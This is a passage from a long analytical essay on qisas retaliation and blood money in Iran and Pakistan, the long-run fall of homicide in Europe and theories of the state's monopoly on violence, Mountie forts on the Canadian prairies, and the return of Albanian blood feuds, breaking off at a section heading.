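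The schools of law differ on what happens when some of the victim's heirs pardon the killer and others want retaliation. In most Sunni schools, one heir's pardon rules out retaliation. Shia law, which Iran follows, lets the other heirs go ahead if they pay for the share of those who forgave. A killer in Iran may therefore have to win over every heir to avoid retaliation.

### Whose life equals whose

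Classical jurists allowed retaliation only against a sane adult who had killed or wounded on purpose. For wounds, they allowed it only where an exact match was possible. Most exempted a Muslim who killed a non-Muslim, a free man who killed a slave, and a father who killed his child. The Hanafis, one of the four Sunni schools, took "a life for a life" more literally and generally allowed retaliation for the killing of a slave or a protected non-Muslim.

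The modern codes no longer include slavery, but Iran's Islamic Penal Code of 2013 keeps several of the other distinctions. A woman's diya is half a man's. For injuries, women and men receive the same amount until the payment passes a third of a man's full diya, after which the woman's payment is halved. Each finger is worth a tenth of the full amount. The sums below are in millions of tomans and assume a full diya of 1.2 billion tomans, the figure behind Ahmadian's examples.

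| Fingers lost | Payment to a man | Payment to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 360 |
| 4 | 480 | 240 |
| 5 | 600 | 300 |

An offender who cuts off four of a woman's fingers therefore owes her less than if he had cut off three. The code requires a state fund to pay her the difference, but he still owes the same amount. If a man murders a woman, her heirs must pay his family half a man's diya before he can be executed. Poor heirs may be unable to afford this payment, even after a court has granted them retaliation.

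In Iran, qisas also depends on religion. It applies to a Jew who murders a Muslim but not to a Muslim who murders a Jew, so a Jewish victim's family has no right to demand a Muslim killer's execution. The Forward's *Iran executes Jewish man whose family had sought to avert death sentence* reports the hanging of Arvin Ghahremani, aged 20, who had killed a Muslim man in a fight in 2022. The victim's family had refused to negotiate.

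Fathers keep their exemption as well. In 2020 an Iranian who had beheaded his teenage daughter, Romina Ashrafi, received nine years in prison. Other relatives are not exempt. In October 2025, according to Iran Human Rights' *Mehdi Moradi and Alireza Alimoradi Hanged for Murder in Hamedan* (2025), the authorities hanged a man and his son-in-law for an honour killing, which is the murder of someone the killers accuse of shaming the family.

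Iran also allows an eye for an eye. A rejected suitor blinded Ameneh Bahrami with acid, and she won a court order to have him blinded in return. In 2011 she pardoned him just before doctors were due to do it. Ahmadian notes that a judicial advisory body has opposed anaesthetics during such punishments, arguing that the offender would then suffer less than his victim.

### How Iran's courts apply qisas

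Iranian law does not divide intentional murder into degrees, so a man who stabs someone in a street fight faces the same sentence as one who planned a killing for months. After a conviction, the victim's heirs choose between execution, blood money and forgiveness. Iran Human Rights' *Naghi Shahi Hanged for Murder in Tabriz* reports that the authorities encourage families who choose execution to attend, and even to carry it out themselves. According to Pascoe and Miao's *Victim–Perpetrator Reconciliation Agreements* (2017), Iran's head of state cannot pardon a killer in a qisas case.

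The court is supposed to make sure that the family retaliates against the right person, but some of its methods are weak. Where there is suspicion but no firm proof, the victim's male relatives can establish guilt by swearing fifty oaths, a procedure called *qasameh*, so the people who want retaliation also supply the evidence for it. Hengaw's *Pezhman Saedi, arrested at 18, executed after conviction* (2026) describes a Kurdish man whom the authorities hanged in January 2026 based only on such oaths.

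The best figures on qisas executions in Iran come from Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Norway. Its *Executions for Murder Charges in 2025* (2026) counts at least 3,597 since 2010, of which at least 747, about a fifth, took place in 2025. The group also counts cases in which the victim's family accepted payment or forgave the killer.

| Year | Qisas executions | Payments and pardons |
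|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 419 | 649 |
| 2025 | 747 | 566 |

In 2025, executions outnumbered recorded pardons for the first time since the group began counting pardons in 2015. The group learns of most pardons from the press and thinks the real number may be several times higher, so the share of Iranian families who choose death may be well below the 57% in its records. It suggests that war and economic decline may explain some of the recent fall in pardons.

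Fewer pardons cannot account for most of the extra executions, because recorded pardons fell by only 83 while executions rose by 328. If the victim's heirs refuse to pardon the killer, the judiciary decides when to carry out the sentence, and it was probably carrying out more of the outstanding death sentences.

The authorities announced fewer than 7% of the qisas executions in 2025, according to a report reposted by Death Penalty News (2026). Counts for 2026 are even less certain. Iran Human Rights' *82 Executions, Including 6 Women, Recorded in August* (2026) confirms 270 qisas executions in the first eight months, or 34 a month, compared with 62 a month in 2025. But the group had received more than 500 reports of executions of all kinds that it could not verify, so the fall may not be real. HRANA's *Death Sentence of Amirhassan Akbari-Monfared Upheld by Supreme Court* gives a much higher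 count, at least 2,003 executions for all offences in the year to October 2026.

Some of these cases never reach a victim's family. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the judiciary announced it had hanged three men over protests in January. It accused them of working for Israel, a security charge that the state brings on its own behalf and that no heir can pardon.

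### The price of a life

Each year the head of Iran's judiciary sets a guide price for diya. Iran Human Rights gives it as 1.2 billion tomans (about €18,000) for a Muslim man and dates it to March 2025, but the official notice it cites is for the year that began in March 2024. The heirs of a murder victim may ask for less or more, with no upper limit, and usually ask for more. Most prisoners' families could not afford even the guide price.

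In June 2026 the authorities hanged Azad Shushtari in Mashhad for a killing in a street fight. According to Iran Human Rights, cited in Death Penalty News (2026), his family had offered 4 billion tomans but could not raise the 6 billion that the victim's family insisted on. Such talks can fail even when both sides would prefer a deal, though the victim's family may simply have wanted him dead.

Suppose the heirs would accept any sum above 2 billion in place of an execution. The prisoner's family offers 4 billion and insists it has no more. If the heirs think there is a 60% chance that the family could find 6 billion, holding out is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 billion to them, which is more than the offer, so they hold out. If the family was telling the truth, the prisoner dies and the heirs lose a payment they would have preferred to the execution.

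An agreement to accept diya does not always prevent an execution. In February 2026 the authorities hanged Reza Karami after his victim's heirs had agreed to take diya and then changed their minds at the last minute, Death Penalty News reported.

Because the state carries out the hanging, a victim's family in Iran can make a credible threat without being dangerous itself. But as in bargaining over an eye, a vindictive family can still get a larger payment than a mild one. If the prisoner's relatives believe that the victim's heirs could never bear to watch a hanging, they have little reason to sell their house to prevent it.

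Mai Sato, the United Nations special rapporteur on Iran, asked the government in March 2025 to consider abolishing diya and to cap it in the meantime. A cap would help poor prisoners whose victims' families would accept the capped amount, but it could lead to the execution of others. With a cap of 1.2 billion, the heirs in the example, who value the execution at 2 billion, would choose it even if the prisoner's family could have paid 4 billion. To prevent this, Iran would also have to limit the heirs' right to demand death.

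### Revenge for an execution

In 2023 Ahmad Hashami, from Miandoab in north-western Iran, killed his brother-in-law in a fight. The authorities hanged him on 17 September 2025. Hashami's brother then went to the supermarket owned by the victim's family and killed two of the victim's relatives.

Iran Human Rights' *Ahmad Hashami’s Execution Leads to Revenge Killings in Miandoab* (2025) relies on an unnamed informant for the motive, but the timing fits a desire to avenge the hanging. The brother did not attack the judge or the prison. Under qisas the victim's family could have spared Ahmad, so his brother could blame them for the hanging. Letting heirs decide exposes them to anger that would partly fall on a prosecutor if one decided on the public's behalf.

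Nobody seems to publish a count of revenge killings after executions, so it is hard to say how often they happen. Hashami's is one case among 747 in a single year. Most condemned men's families evidently do not retaliate, perhaps because they accept the verdict or fear the same court.

### Pakistan turns murder into a private claim

Pakistan inherited the penal code that the British wrote for India in 1860. Under it, murder was an offence against the state, and the victim's family could not release the killer. In 1980 Gul Hasan Khan, who had been sentenced to death, told the Peshawar High Court that his victim's heirs had forgiven him and that a law which ignored their pardon was un-Islamic. The judges agreed. *Blood pardons* argues that they overlooked scholars such as Muhammad Asad, who thought that the power to forgive belonged to the community or the state.

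The Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1989 and told the government to replace the code's provisions on murder. President Ghulam Ishaq Khan did so by ordinance in 1990, under an interim government. Parliament made the ordinance permanent in 1997 without debate.

Khan and Human Rights Watch both say the ordinance went further than the court had asked, because the judges had allowed settlements only for unintentional killings. This is hard to reconcile with the case itself, since Gul Hasan had been sentenced for murder and the Peshawar judgment in his favour was based on the heirs' right to pardon a murderer.

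Under the new law, heirs can forgive the killer or settle with him even after his conviction. A judge may reject the settlement or imprison the killer anyway, but Human Rights Watch finds that judges rarely do. Tahir Wasti, a legal scholar who examined court records from southern Punjab, found that murder convictions fell in the decade after 1990. One would expect this when killers can avoid trial through payment or intimidation, but his cases come from one region, and policing and politics also changed in those years.

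The most famous settlement followed a shooting in Lahore in January 2011, when Raymond Davis, an American contractor for the CIA, killed two men at a traffic junction. The United States paid the families a reported $2.3 million, and on 16 March the court freed Davis without trying him for the killings. The payment ended a diplomatic crisis that had lasted less than two months.

### Pardons from people with no choice

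In November 2021 villagers found the bruised body of Nazim Jokhio at a farmhouse near Karachi owned by two brothers, both tribal chiefs and members of parliament. He had filmed their guests hunting a protected bird. His widow, Shireen, later said in a video that she forgave the accused because she was "weak" and could not fight the case alone. She repeated this in court, and the judge granted the brothers bail.

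Human Rights Watch also describes the case of Salahuddin Ayubi, a robbery suspect with mental disabilities who died in police custody in 2019 with marks of torture on his body. His father accused three officers, but the family pardoned them within weeks.

A victim's family may still face pressure to pardon the killer after a court has sentenced him to death. In 2018 a man shot and killed Asma Rani, a medical student, in Kohat after she refused his proposal of marriage. A court sentenced him to death in June 2021, and soon afterwards her family pardoned him at a jirga, a council of elders. DW's *How 'blood money' laws allow murderers to be pardoned* (2021) reports suspicions that the family acted under duress. The family's lawyer told DW that a pardon follows most death sentences for murder in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province that includes Kohat.

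We cannot estimate from these cases what share of pardons are forced, since families who forgive freely seldom make the news. But the cases show how the right to pardon can endanger the person who holds it. Under the old code, a killer might still have threatened witnesses, but Shireen Jokhio could not have ended the case by forgiving him. Once the law let her do so, powerful men had a reason to pressure her.

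Money is a problem for poor offenders too. Pakistan sets the minimum diyat (its spelling of diya) for both men and women at the value of 30,630 grams of silver. In July 2026 that minimum was 19,352,390 rupees, up 97% in a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Govt almost doubles diyat amount* (2026). The weight had not changed, so the whole increase came from the price of silver.

In September 2025, a Senate committee had approved a bill for a rise of about this size, to a minimum of 45,000 grams of silver. Business Recorder's *Senate panel approves PPC amendment bill* (2025) valued that amount at 15 to 20 million rupees. One senator dissented because of the burden on poor convicts (Republic Policy, *Senate panel approves key legal reforms, including higher diyat value*). At the silver price of July 2026, 45,000 grams would cost about 28 million rupees.

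### Honour killings and the missing accuser

Letting the heirs decide whether to punish or pardon a killer fails when the killer belongs to their own family. If a man kills his sister for choosing her own husband, their parents are usually among her heirs. They may pardon him because they approved of the killing or because they don't want to lose a son as well as a daughter.

Parliament tried to deal with this in 2004 by setting a minimum prison term for honour killings, but families could still settle. In July 2016 the brother of Qandeel Baloch, a social-media celebrity, strangled her and confessed to doing it for honour. RFE/RL's *Pakistani Bill To Combat 'Honor Killings' Wins Committee Approval* (2016) describes how her death revived a stalled reform. Under the law parliament passed that October, a family can still save an honour killer from execution, but he must serve a life sentence.

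The reform came too late to apply to her case, and an appeal court acquitted her brother in February 2022 after their parents had pardoned him. Under the reform, the life sentence depends on proof that the motive was honour, so a family that says the quarrel was about land can still pardon the killer completely. Dawn's *Senate committee seeks stronger reforms against honour killings, illegal jirgas* (2026) reports concerns that cases are being reclassified in this way, along with intimidation of witnesses and very low conviction rates in Sindh and Balochistan.

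The Sustainable Social Development Organisation, a Pakistani research group, counted 547 reported honour killings in 2024 and put the conviction rate at about 0.5%. Many of those cases were still in court, so the final rate should be higher, but it would have to be far higher to be a deterrent.

On 28 October 2026 another Senate committee postponed a further bill, which would tighten penalties and cover people who incite killings through jirgas. The law minister objected that the existing law already has many safeguards and that the main failures lie in investigation, prosecution and enforcement (Abbasi, 2026, *senate committee further delays bill to prevent honour killings*). He has a point about enforcement, but police have less reason to investigate carefully when they expect the family to withdraw the case.

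### Prison after a pardon

In several countries, a murder victim's heirs can spare the killer's life, but courts can still sentence him to a lesser punishment. In a 2017 study, Pascoe and Miao compare thirteen jurisdictions that combine the death penalty with Islamic rules on blood money. The table lists some of the sentences that courts there could impose after a settlement at the time.

| Jurisdiction | Sentence after a pardon or payment |
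|---|---|
| Libya | Life in prison, mandatory |
| Yemen | Up to 15 years |
| Sudan | Up to 10 years and a fine |
| Iran | 3 to 10 years |
| Most northern Nigerian states | 1 year and 100 lashes |
| Saudi Arabia | Usually 5 years or less, by most reports |

Saudi judges have wide discretion and can impose much harsher sentences, including death, even after the heirs have forgiven the killer. As in Iran, the head of state cannot pardon him in a qisas case. Saudi heirs have sometimes asked for many millions of riyals, and tribes raise the money through public appeals.

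Governments have their own reasons for keeping such a system. Pascoe and Miao argue that settlements let a state execute fewer people without formally narrowing the death penalty. China, which has no such religious rule, also spares some murderers whose families compensate the victim's family.

### Should heirs decide?

The best argument for leaving the decision to heirs is probably that they can show mercy. Iran Human Rights recorded 3,401 pardons and settlements between 2021 and 2025, and most of the people concerned might otherwise have been hanged. Arzoo Osanloo, an anthropologist who studied forgiveness in Iran, describes social workers, actors and charities who plead with bereaved families and raise money for them. A relative can also forgive for reasons that a judge could not cite in a ruling. If the victim was the household's main earner, payment gives the family financial support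 that an execution would not.

Defenders add that families need to be heard. In *A Look at the Role of Qisas in Murder Cases*, Yousefi disputes their belief that retaliation gives relatives satisfaction and deters other killers. He points to evidence that insisting on retaliation can prolong a family's grief, and to countries that abolished the death penalty without a rise in murder. The experience of those countries weakens the case for execution more than the case for consulting the family, since a court could consult the family without letting them decide.

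The design of qisas gives some support to the argument that it ends feuds, because it limits revenge to the killer and a settlement gives both families a public reason to stop. It is much less clear whether qisas ends feuds in practice. Families who settle were probably less hostile to begin with, so a lasting peace between them would not prove that the payment caused it.

Critics object most of all to treating murder as a private dispute. The United Nations Human Rights Committee told Yemen in 2005 that giving the victim's family the main say over an execution, on the basis of payment, breached the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Some Muslim critics make a similar argument from scripture. Dawn's *Qisas & diyat laws* (2023) argues that Quran 2:178 and 2:179 address Muslim society as a whole, so courts should punish a murderer even when the heirs appear to have forgiven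 him. That would protect a widow from threats meant to make her forgive the killer, but where the death penalty exists it could also remove a prisoner's best chance of avoiding execution.

Libya's rule avoids this problem in principle, since the heirs can save the killer's life but cannot free him. He then has less to gain by threatening them, though he still has a strong reason to do so if he faces execution. Pakistan adopted much the same rule for honour killings in 2016, and its experience since then suggests that the rule does little good unless police and prosecutors can prove what happened without the family's help.

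## The state monopoly on violence and the fall of homicide in Europe

Iran and Pakistan let a victim's family decide whether the state punishes a killer. European states gradually took that decision away from families, and homicide later became much rarer in much of Europe. Many scholars think the growth of state power explains most of the decline.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people with no common power over them will fight, even if most would prefer peace. Each has reason to fear the others, so he may attack first for safety, or answer a small insult with violence to keep his reputation. A ruler strong enough to punish everybody removes both motives. In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a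 territory. Private people may still use force, for instance in self-defence, but only where the state permits it.

Such a state removes the need to be vindictive, but that does not explain why people would stop. Norbert Elias, another German sociologist, offered an explanation in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). Medieval knights lived by fighting and gained little by holding back. Once kings controlled most of the armed force, a nobleman had to seek his fortune at court, where he did better by hiding his anger and planning ahead than by fighting. Trade had a similar effect, because a merchant who attacked people he depended on would harm his own business. Over generations this outside pressure became a habit of self-control, which spread from the court to other classes. If Elias is right, violence should have fallen first among the elite and in places where states and markets were growing.

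### Eisner's figures

The criminologist Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, gathered about 390 local estimates of homicide rates from before national statistics existed. Historians had derived these from coroners' inquests, trial records and lists of people banished for killing. For later periods he used police and death statistics from ten countries. The table gives his average homicide rates per 100,000 people a year. An asterisk marks a figure based on fewer than five estimates.

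| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200–1400 | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 1400–1500 | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 1500–1600 | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1650–1700 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3* | – |
| 1750–1800 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
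| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The fifteenth-century figures for Scandinavia and the Low Countries are not far below the death rate from the Enga wars of 1991 to 2010.

Homicide seems to have fallen first in England and the Low Countries. English rates were mostly between 3 and 10 per 100,000 people a year by the late sixteenth century, but almost no usable records survive from about 1350 to 1559, so nobody can say when the fall began. Stockholm, Turku and Arboga, three towns in the Swedish kingdom, still had rates of 30 to 60 around 1600. Swedish rates began to fall in about 1620, and the national rate was 1.3 by 1754. In Italy, rates fell steeply only after the middle of the nineteenth century. In the early 1880s the district of Palermo still had a rate of 45, compared with less than 4 in the district of Milan.

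The drop in the German homicide rate from 37 to 16 around 1400 is probably not real. The estimates before then come mainly from lists of banished suspects, many of whom had fled, and those afterwards mainly from trials, which recorded fewer of the killers.

### Who stopped killing

Medieval nobles were at least as violent as their neighbours. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, they made up about 4% of the population but 18% of the violent offenders in court records, though only 4% of the murderers. In Sardinia, where families still feuded, some 6,000 nobles committed 51 recorded homicides between 1767 and 1789, a rate of 37 per 100,000 a year, about the same as on the rest of the island. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the historian Pieter Spierenburg found that wealthy churchgoers gave up violence after 1620 while poorer men went on fighting with knives.

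In the lecture slides *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, Eisner argues that elites had to become peaceful before anyone else did. He coded the deaths of all 1,513 rulers of 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800 and compared the killings with the general homicide rate. His argument fits Elias's account, although kings could become less likely to be killed without becoming less violent themselves.

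Most of the fall was in killings of men. Between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, the homicide rate was around 30 per 100,000 and women were about 7% of victims. In the eighteenth century, the rate was around 3 and women were 27% of victims. Killings of men therefore fell from about 28 to 2.2 per 100,000 of the whole population, while killings of women fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. Family members committed fewer than one in ten medieval homicides but more than half of those in England in the 1850s and 1860s. The killings that disappeared had mostly happened in fights between men who knew each other, often in or near a tavern and often over an insult.

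Courts had once been lenient about such fights. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen fatally stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled the killing an "honorable manslaughter". Oechen paid the dead man's family and remained a respectable citizen.

### The rise after 1960

Homicide in western Europe reached its lowest recorded level around 1950, at 0.4 to 0.6 per 100,000. It then rose from the early 1960s to the early 1990s. In *Modernity Strikes Back*, Eisner (2008) traces this rise in long series from seventeen countries and finds that it too came mainly from violence between men in public places. Doctors were saving more of the wounded by then, so violence probably rose more than homicide did.

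The rise is hard to reconcile with Elias's theory, since European states were growing, trade was expanding and the continent was largely at peace. Some of his followers call it a "decivilizing process", but Eisner objects that this names the increase without explaining it. He prefers Weber's idea that each society has a shared ideal of how to conduct one's life, which schools, churches and families pass on. On this view, violence rose when the ideal of self-discipline lost some of its influence. That is possible, but hard to test unless researchers measure the ideal separately from the violence.

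Rates have fallen again since the early 1990s. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* extends Eisner's series to 2023 using death certificates collected by the World Health Organization. Most western European countries now have rates near or below 1. Italy, for centuries the most violent of the five regions in the table, has a rate of about 0.6.

### How far to trust a medieval homicide rate

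To calculate a medieval homicide rate, historians divide the killings in a set of records by the number of years covered and by the population. In 1278 royal judges in London recorded 145 killings since their last visit 25 years earlier, or 5.8 a year. The rate was 14.5 per 100,000 if London had 40,000 people, and 7.25 if it had 80,000, a figure some historians favour for around 1300.

Errors in population estimates have affected the published homicide rates. One widely used study of English crime assumed that Hertfordshire had at most 12,000 people in the late sixteenth century. Later research puts the number at about 58,000, which cuts the county's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6. Correcting the population of Sussex in the same way lowers its rate from 8.9 to 2.4. Such errors can also make rates too low. The estimates for Augsburg use a population of 17,000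 for the whole period from 1338 to 1399, although the Black Death reached the city in 1349 and may have killed a third of its people. With only 12,000 inhabitants, the rate for the later years would be about 40% higher.

Homicide rates for small towns are also unreliable. Vadstena in Sweden shrank at one point to about 400 people, so a single killing in a year made a rate of 250 per 100,000. Large towns attracted boatmen, carters and soldiers, who were counted as homicide victims if they were killed there but left out of the population figure, which inflates the rate.

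Historians have also tended to distrust low numbers. The famous rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford comes from six years of coroners' records. The historian who calculated it dropped the first and last years because they contained few killings, which he took to mean that records were missing. For Nuremberg, another historian left out every year without a recorded homicide and arrived at rates between 20 and 65. If the years with no homicides but other recorded crimes are included, the average over eighty years is about 7.5.

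Critics conclude from such cases that nobody has proved a continuous decline since the Middle Ages. They accept that killing became rarer during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in places with better records, such as Amsterdam, Stockholm and London, but they point to later rises, for example in the industrial towns of northern England and Scotland between the 1820s and 1840s.

Eisner replies that he is looking for a tenfold to fiftyfold change, which would show up even if the estimates were quite inaccurate. If every medieval estimate were three times too high, his average of 32 for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries would fall to about 11, still nearly eight times his twentieth-century average of 1.4. Missing cases would also mean that the early rates were higher than the records suggest, and in Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a trial. Modern medicine weakens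 his case, because it reduces deaths even when violence stays the same. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day, and doctors today could save most of those. But medicine did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, so it cannot explain the earlier fall.

Homicide in Europe therefore seems very likely to have fallen a great deal, and the evidence for the fall after 1600 is fairly secure. The medieval figures are too weak to show how large the overall fall was, when it started, or whether one medieval town was more dangerous than another.

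### Did stronger policing come first?

The English homicide rate fell long before London acquired its Metropolitan Police in 1829, which suggests that fear of the police did not cause the fall. By then the rate had been at about 2 or below for roughly a century. Italian cities had large police forces much earlier, with one officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, but remained violent. The Low Countries became peaceful early, although they were a loose association of provinces and towns with no strong central government.

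English kings gained legal authority over killing well before homicide fell. They had taken the punishment of killers away from families by the end of the twelfth century, yet Eisner's average for England over the next two hundred years is 23 homicides per 100,000 people a year. Some families no doubt found it safer to go to court than to take revenge, but royal authority did not stop men from killing each other in quarrels.

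Evidence from continental courts better supports the view that the state reduced homicide. During the sixteenth century, judges there increasingly punished killers instead of helping families to settle. In Zurich, the city's peace came to matter more than the notion of honourable manslaughter between 1480 and 1530. The historian Xavier Rousseaux thinks such stricter prosecution helped to reduce homicide, and the timing fits reasonably well in the Low Countries.

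Sweden is harder to judge. Arne Jarrick and Johan Söderberg, who studied its towns, found no growth in state intervention that could explain the fall in homicide after about 1630, and gave more weight to Lutheran teaching about sin and sympathy for the weak. But very close to the start of that fall, in 1614, 1623 and 1634, the Swedish crown set up courts of appeal and had them review death sentences from the lower courts. This timing doesn't prove that the courts caused the fall, since the crown was also tightening its hold on the church, the army and taxation.

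### Legitimacy

Randolph Roth, a historian at Ohio State University, thinks people's feelings about their government matter more to the homicide rate than its power to punish them. In a lecture published as the National Institute of Justice's *Why Is the United States the Most Homicidal Nation*, he lists four conditions for a low rate of homicide among unrelated adults. People must believe that the government is stable and its courts unbiased. They must also trust the officials who run it, feel some kinship with their fellow citizens, and be able to win respect without violence. Roth argues that people can let an insult pass if they feel they count in society, but may treat every slight as a threat if they feel shut out.

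Roth thinks law enforcement alone can hold the homicide rate down to about 10 per 100,000. With all four conditions in place it can fall to 1 or 2, and if political order collapses it can pass 100. He points to nineteenth-century France, where killings rose around the revolutions of 1830 and 1848 and the defeat of 1870–71. They rose even in Corsica, far from the fighting in Paris. After the Soviet Union broke up, rates reached 25 to 35 in Russia and Estonia but only 10 to 15 in Lithuania, where far fewer people were ethnic Russians who had lost their former status.

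Roth's British example is less convincing. He says the homicide rate in Britain halved after the Second Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, and halved again after the Third extended it to the countryside in 1884. Two such drops would have taken the English rate from 1.6 to about 0.4. Eisner's averages are 1.3 for 1875–99 and 0.8 for 1900–24, a slower fall that halves the 1.6 rate only once. Roth may be using a narrower set of killings, and averages over 25 years can hide sudden changes. Still, the figures do not show that extending the vote had the immediate effect he describes.

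Legitimacy helps explain differences in homicide that state power does not. Early modern Italian states had at least as many officials and courts as England or Sweden. The historian Peter Blastenbrei, writing about Rome, suggests that northern Europeans came to accept the state as their own, while a deep rift remained between Italians and their rulers. A man who distrusts the courts has reason to keep his reputation for revenge, however many police there are. Eisner leans towards this view and thinks the long-run fall in homicide matches trust in the state better than it matches coercion.

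### Self-control

The mechanism Elias proposed, greater self-control, is difficult to observe because nobody can test people who died centuries ago. If the only evidence for it is that violence fell, using it to explain that fall is circular.

In his *Tendencias* slides, Eisner also compares homicide with the number of books printed per 1,000 inhabitants in thirteen European regions between 1450 and 1800, on the theory that reading trains people to sit still and think before they act. Homicide was lower where and when there were more books, and differences in book production account statistically for 54% of the variation in homicide. The correlation is strong, but anything else that grew steadily over those 350 years would probably correlate strongly with homicide too. Richer regions also printed more books and had better courts.

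Elias's theory also has difficulty with revenge, which can take a great deal of self-control. It explains a man lashing out when drunk better than a man killing because his family expects it. A Montenegrin avenger observed truces, spared women and children, and might wait years for his chance. Even the tavern fights were less wild than they look. In early modern Scandinavia, men boxed each other's ears, issued challenges and made peace for a while before fighting again.

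The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had a better explanation for men who feel little urge to avenge an insult. He thought violence declined as people became less bound to their group, and he gave the vendetta as an example. Once a man's standing no longer depends on his family's honour, an insult to the family does him little harm, and he can easily ignore it. Elias's explanation implies that people still feel the urge to retaliate but have learned to master it, while Durkheim's implies that many no longer feel much of an urge. We cannot tell from homicide rates alone which of these happened.

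### The Mounties on the Canadian prairies

The economist Pascual Restrepo compared places on the Canadian prairies that the state reached early with places that it reached late. Settlers moved to Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba in large numbers between the 1890s and about 1920. The Mounted Police, or Mounties, had already built forts there, but a fort could protect only the settlements within reach. Restrepo used a settlement's distance from the nearest fort as a measure of how weak the state's monopoly on force had been there.

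*Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015) reports that in 2014, communities at least 62 miles from a former Mountie fort had 45% more homicides per head than closer ones, and 55% more violent crime. The gap remained after adjustment for population size and urbanisation, even though the Mounties had long since extended their authority to the whole region.

No homicide statistics exist for the settlement years, so Restrepo used the 1911 census. Settlements far from the forts had more widows than widowers, which suggests that many men were dying there. Restrepo suspects homicide, but accidents at work could also have killed more men than women in remote places, so this is the weakest part of the evidence.

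Restrepo also studied 737 ice hockey players from the prairies who appeared in the National Hockey League between 1980 and 2007. Those born beyond the reach of the old forts averaged about 1.4 penalty minutes a game, against 1.0 for the others, which adds up to about 100 extra minutes over a career. The difference held between players on the same team and in the same position, and after he allowed for age, experience, height and weight. The players all had the same referees, so present-day policing at home cannot easily explain the difference. Restrepo thinks the players with more penalties had grown up with a code of honour under which a man is expected to hit back.

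The government did not choose the sites of the forts at random. The forts may have stood on better land or nearer to trade routes, and quieter families may have preferred to settle beside them. Penalties also measure rough play in general, not just retaliation. But if Restrepo is right, a habit of retaliation can last about a century after the conditions that made it useful have gone, so where the state arrives late, people may stay vindictive for generations after it can protect them.

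He does find that such habits can change. According to the abstract quoted in *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015), early police control displaced the violent customs some immigrants had brought with them. Experienced hockey players also showed less influence from their birthplace than newcomers did.

### Killing by the state

Homicide rates leave out most of the people whom states kill. Eisner follows the usual definition, which excludes deaths in war, executions and killings by police officers acting within the rules. Iran Human Rights counted 747 executions for murder in 2025. Iran's homicide rate would not include them, although they come to about 0.8 per 100,000 Iranians, which equals the English homicide rate of the early twentieth century.

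The omission matters most for the years when European homicide was approaching its lowest point. Between 1941 and 1945, Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. At a homicide rate of 1 per 100,000, a population of 300 million would take 2,000 years to reach six million homicides. Eisner's German series has no figures between 1914 and 1948.

Most states that hold a monopoly on violence do not commit genocide, and armed bands have carried out massacres where the state had collapsed, so one can argue that such crimes are not caused by the monopoly itself. But the monopoly does remove one restraint, the fear of revenge, which gives a family a reason not to kill its neighbours. A government that has disarmed its subjects has little to fear from them. Hobbes accepted this danger because he thought civil war was worse. John Locke answered in 1689 that it made no sense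 to escape from polecats and foxes only to be eaten by lions. He wanted to put rulers under laws they could not set aside, which Hobbes had thought impossible without a further power above them.

Solidarity within a group can also involve violence against outsiders. Roth observes that winning a race war is sometimes the most effective way to reduce killing among the winners. Among the European colonists of New England, homicide fell from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to about 1 by the end of the eighteenth century. Roth links this fall to the Protestant and racial unity that the colonists developed while fighting Native peoples and the French.

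The Mounties also brought peace to some people in ways that harmed others. Their force began in 1873 as the North-West Mounted Police and combined military, police and judicial powers. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives describes how it enforced a pass system that had no basis in law. Indigenous people needed a pass to leave their reserves, even though many had to travel to nearby towns to earn a living. White settlers near a fort could rely on the police to protect their property, but their Indigenous neighbours had no comparable protection against the police.

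## The return of revenge where the state is weak or distrusted: Albania since 1991 and American cities

On the Canadian prairies, a habit of retaliation may have lasted a century after the police arrived. Albania's communist government went much further than the Mounties in suppressing revenge and nearly ended feuding, but the killings began again soon after it fell. The police never left Philadelphia and Chicago, yet many young men in parts of those cities have relied on a reputation for retaliating.

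### How the communists suppressed feuds

*Blood Feuds in contemporary Albania* (2017), a report by the Belgian asylum office (CGRS), draws on interviews with Albanian officials, judges and campaigners. They agreed that the communist government, in power from 1944, had suppressed feuds effectively. It made revenge killing punishable by death, banished feuding families to different parts of the country, and locked the written texts of the Kanun in an archive.

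Mustafa and Young add that the government disarmed the population. From the late 1960s it also collectivized land and animals in the Shala Valley, which left families with less to fight over. Even so, some feuds continued.

Luigj Mila, a campaigner in Shkodër, the main northern city, told the Belgian researchers that the regime taught people to see enemies everywhere and rely on themselves. He thinks this later made some of them more willing to take justice into their own hands. That is plausible, but most families did not return to feuding, even though the whole country had lived under the same regime.

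### The 1990s and the collapse of 1997

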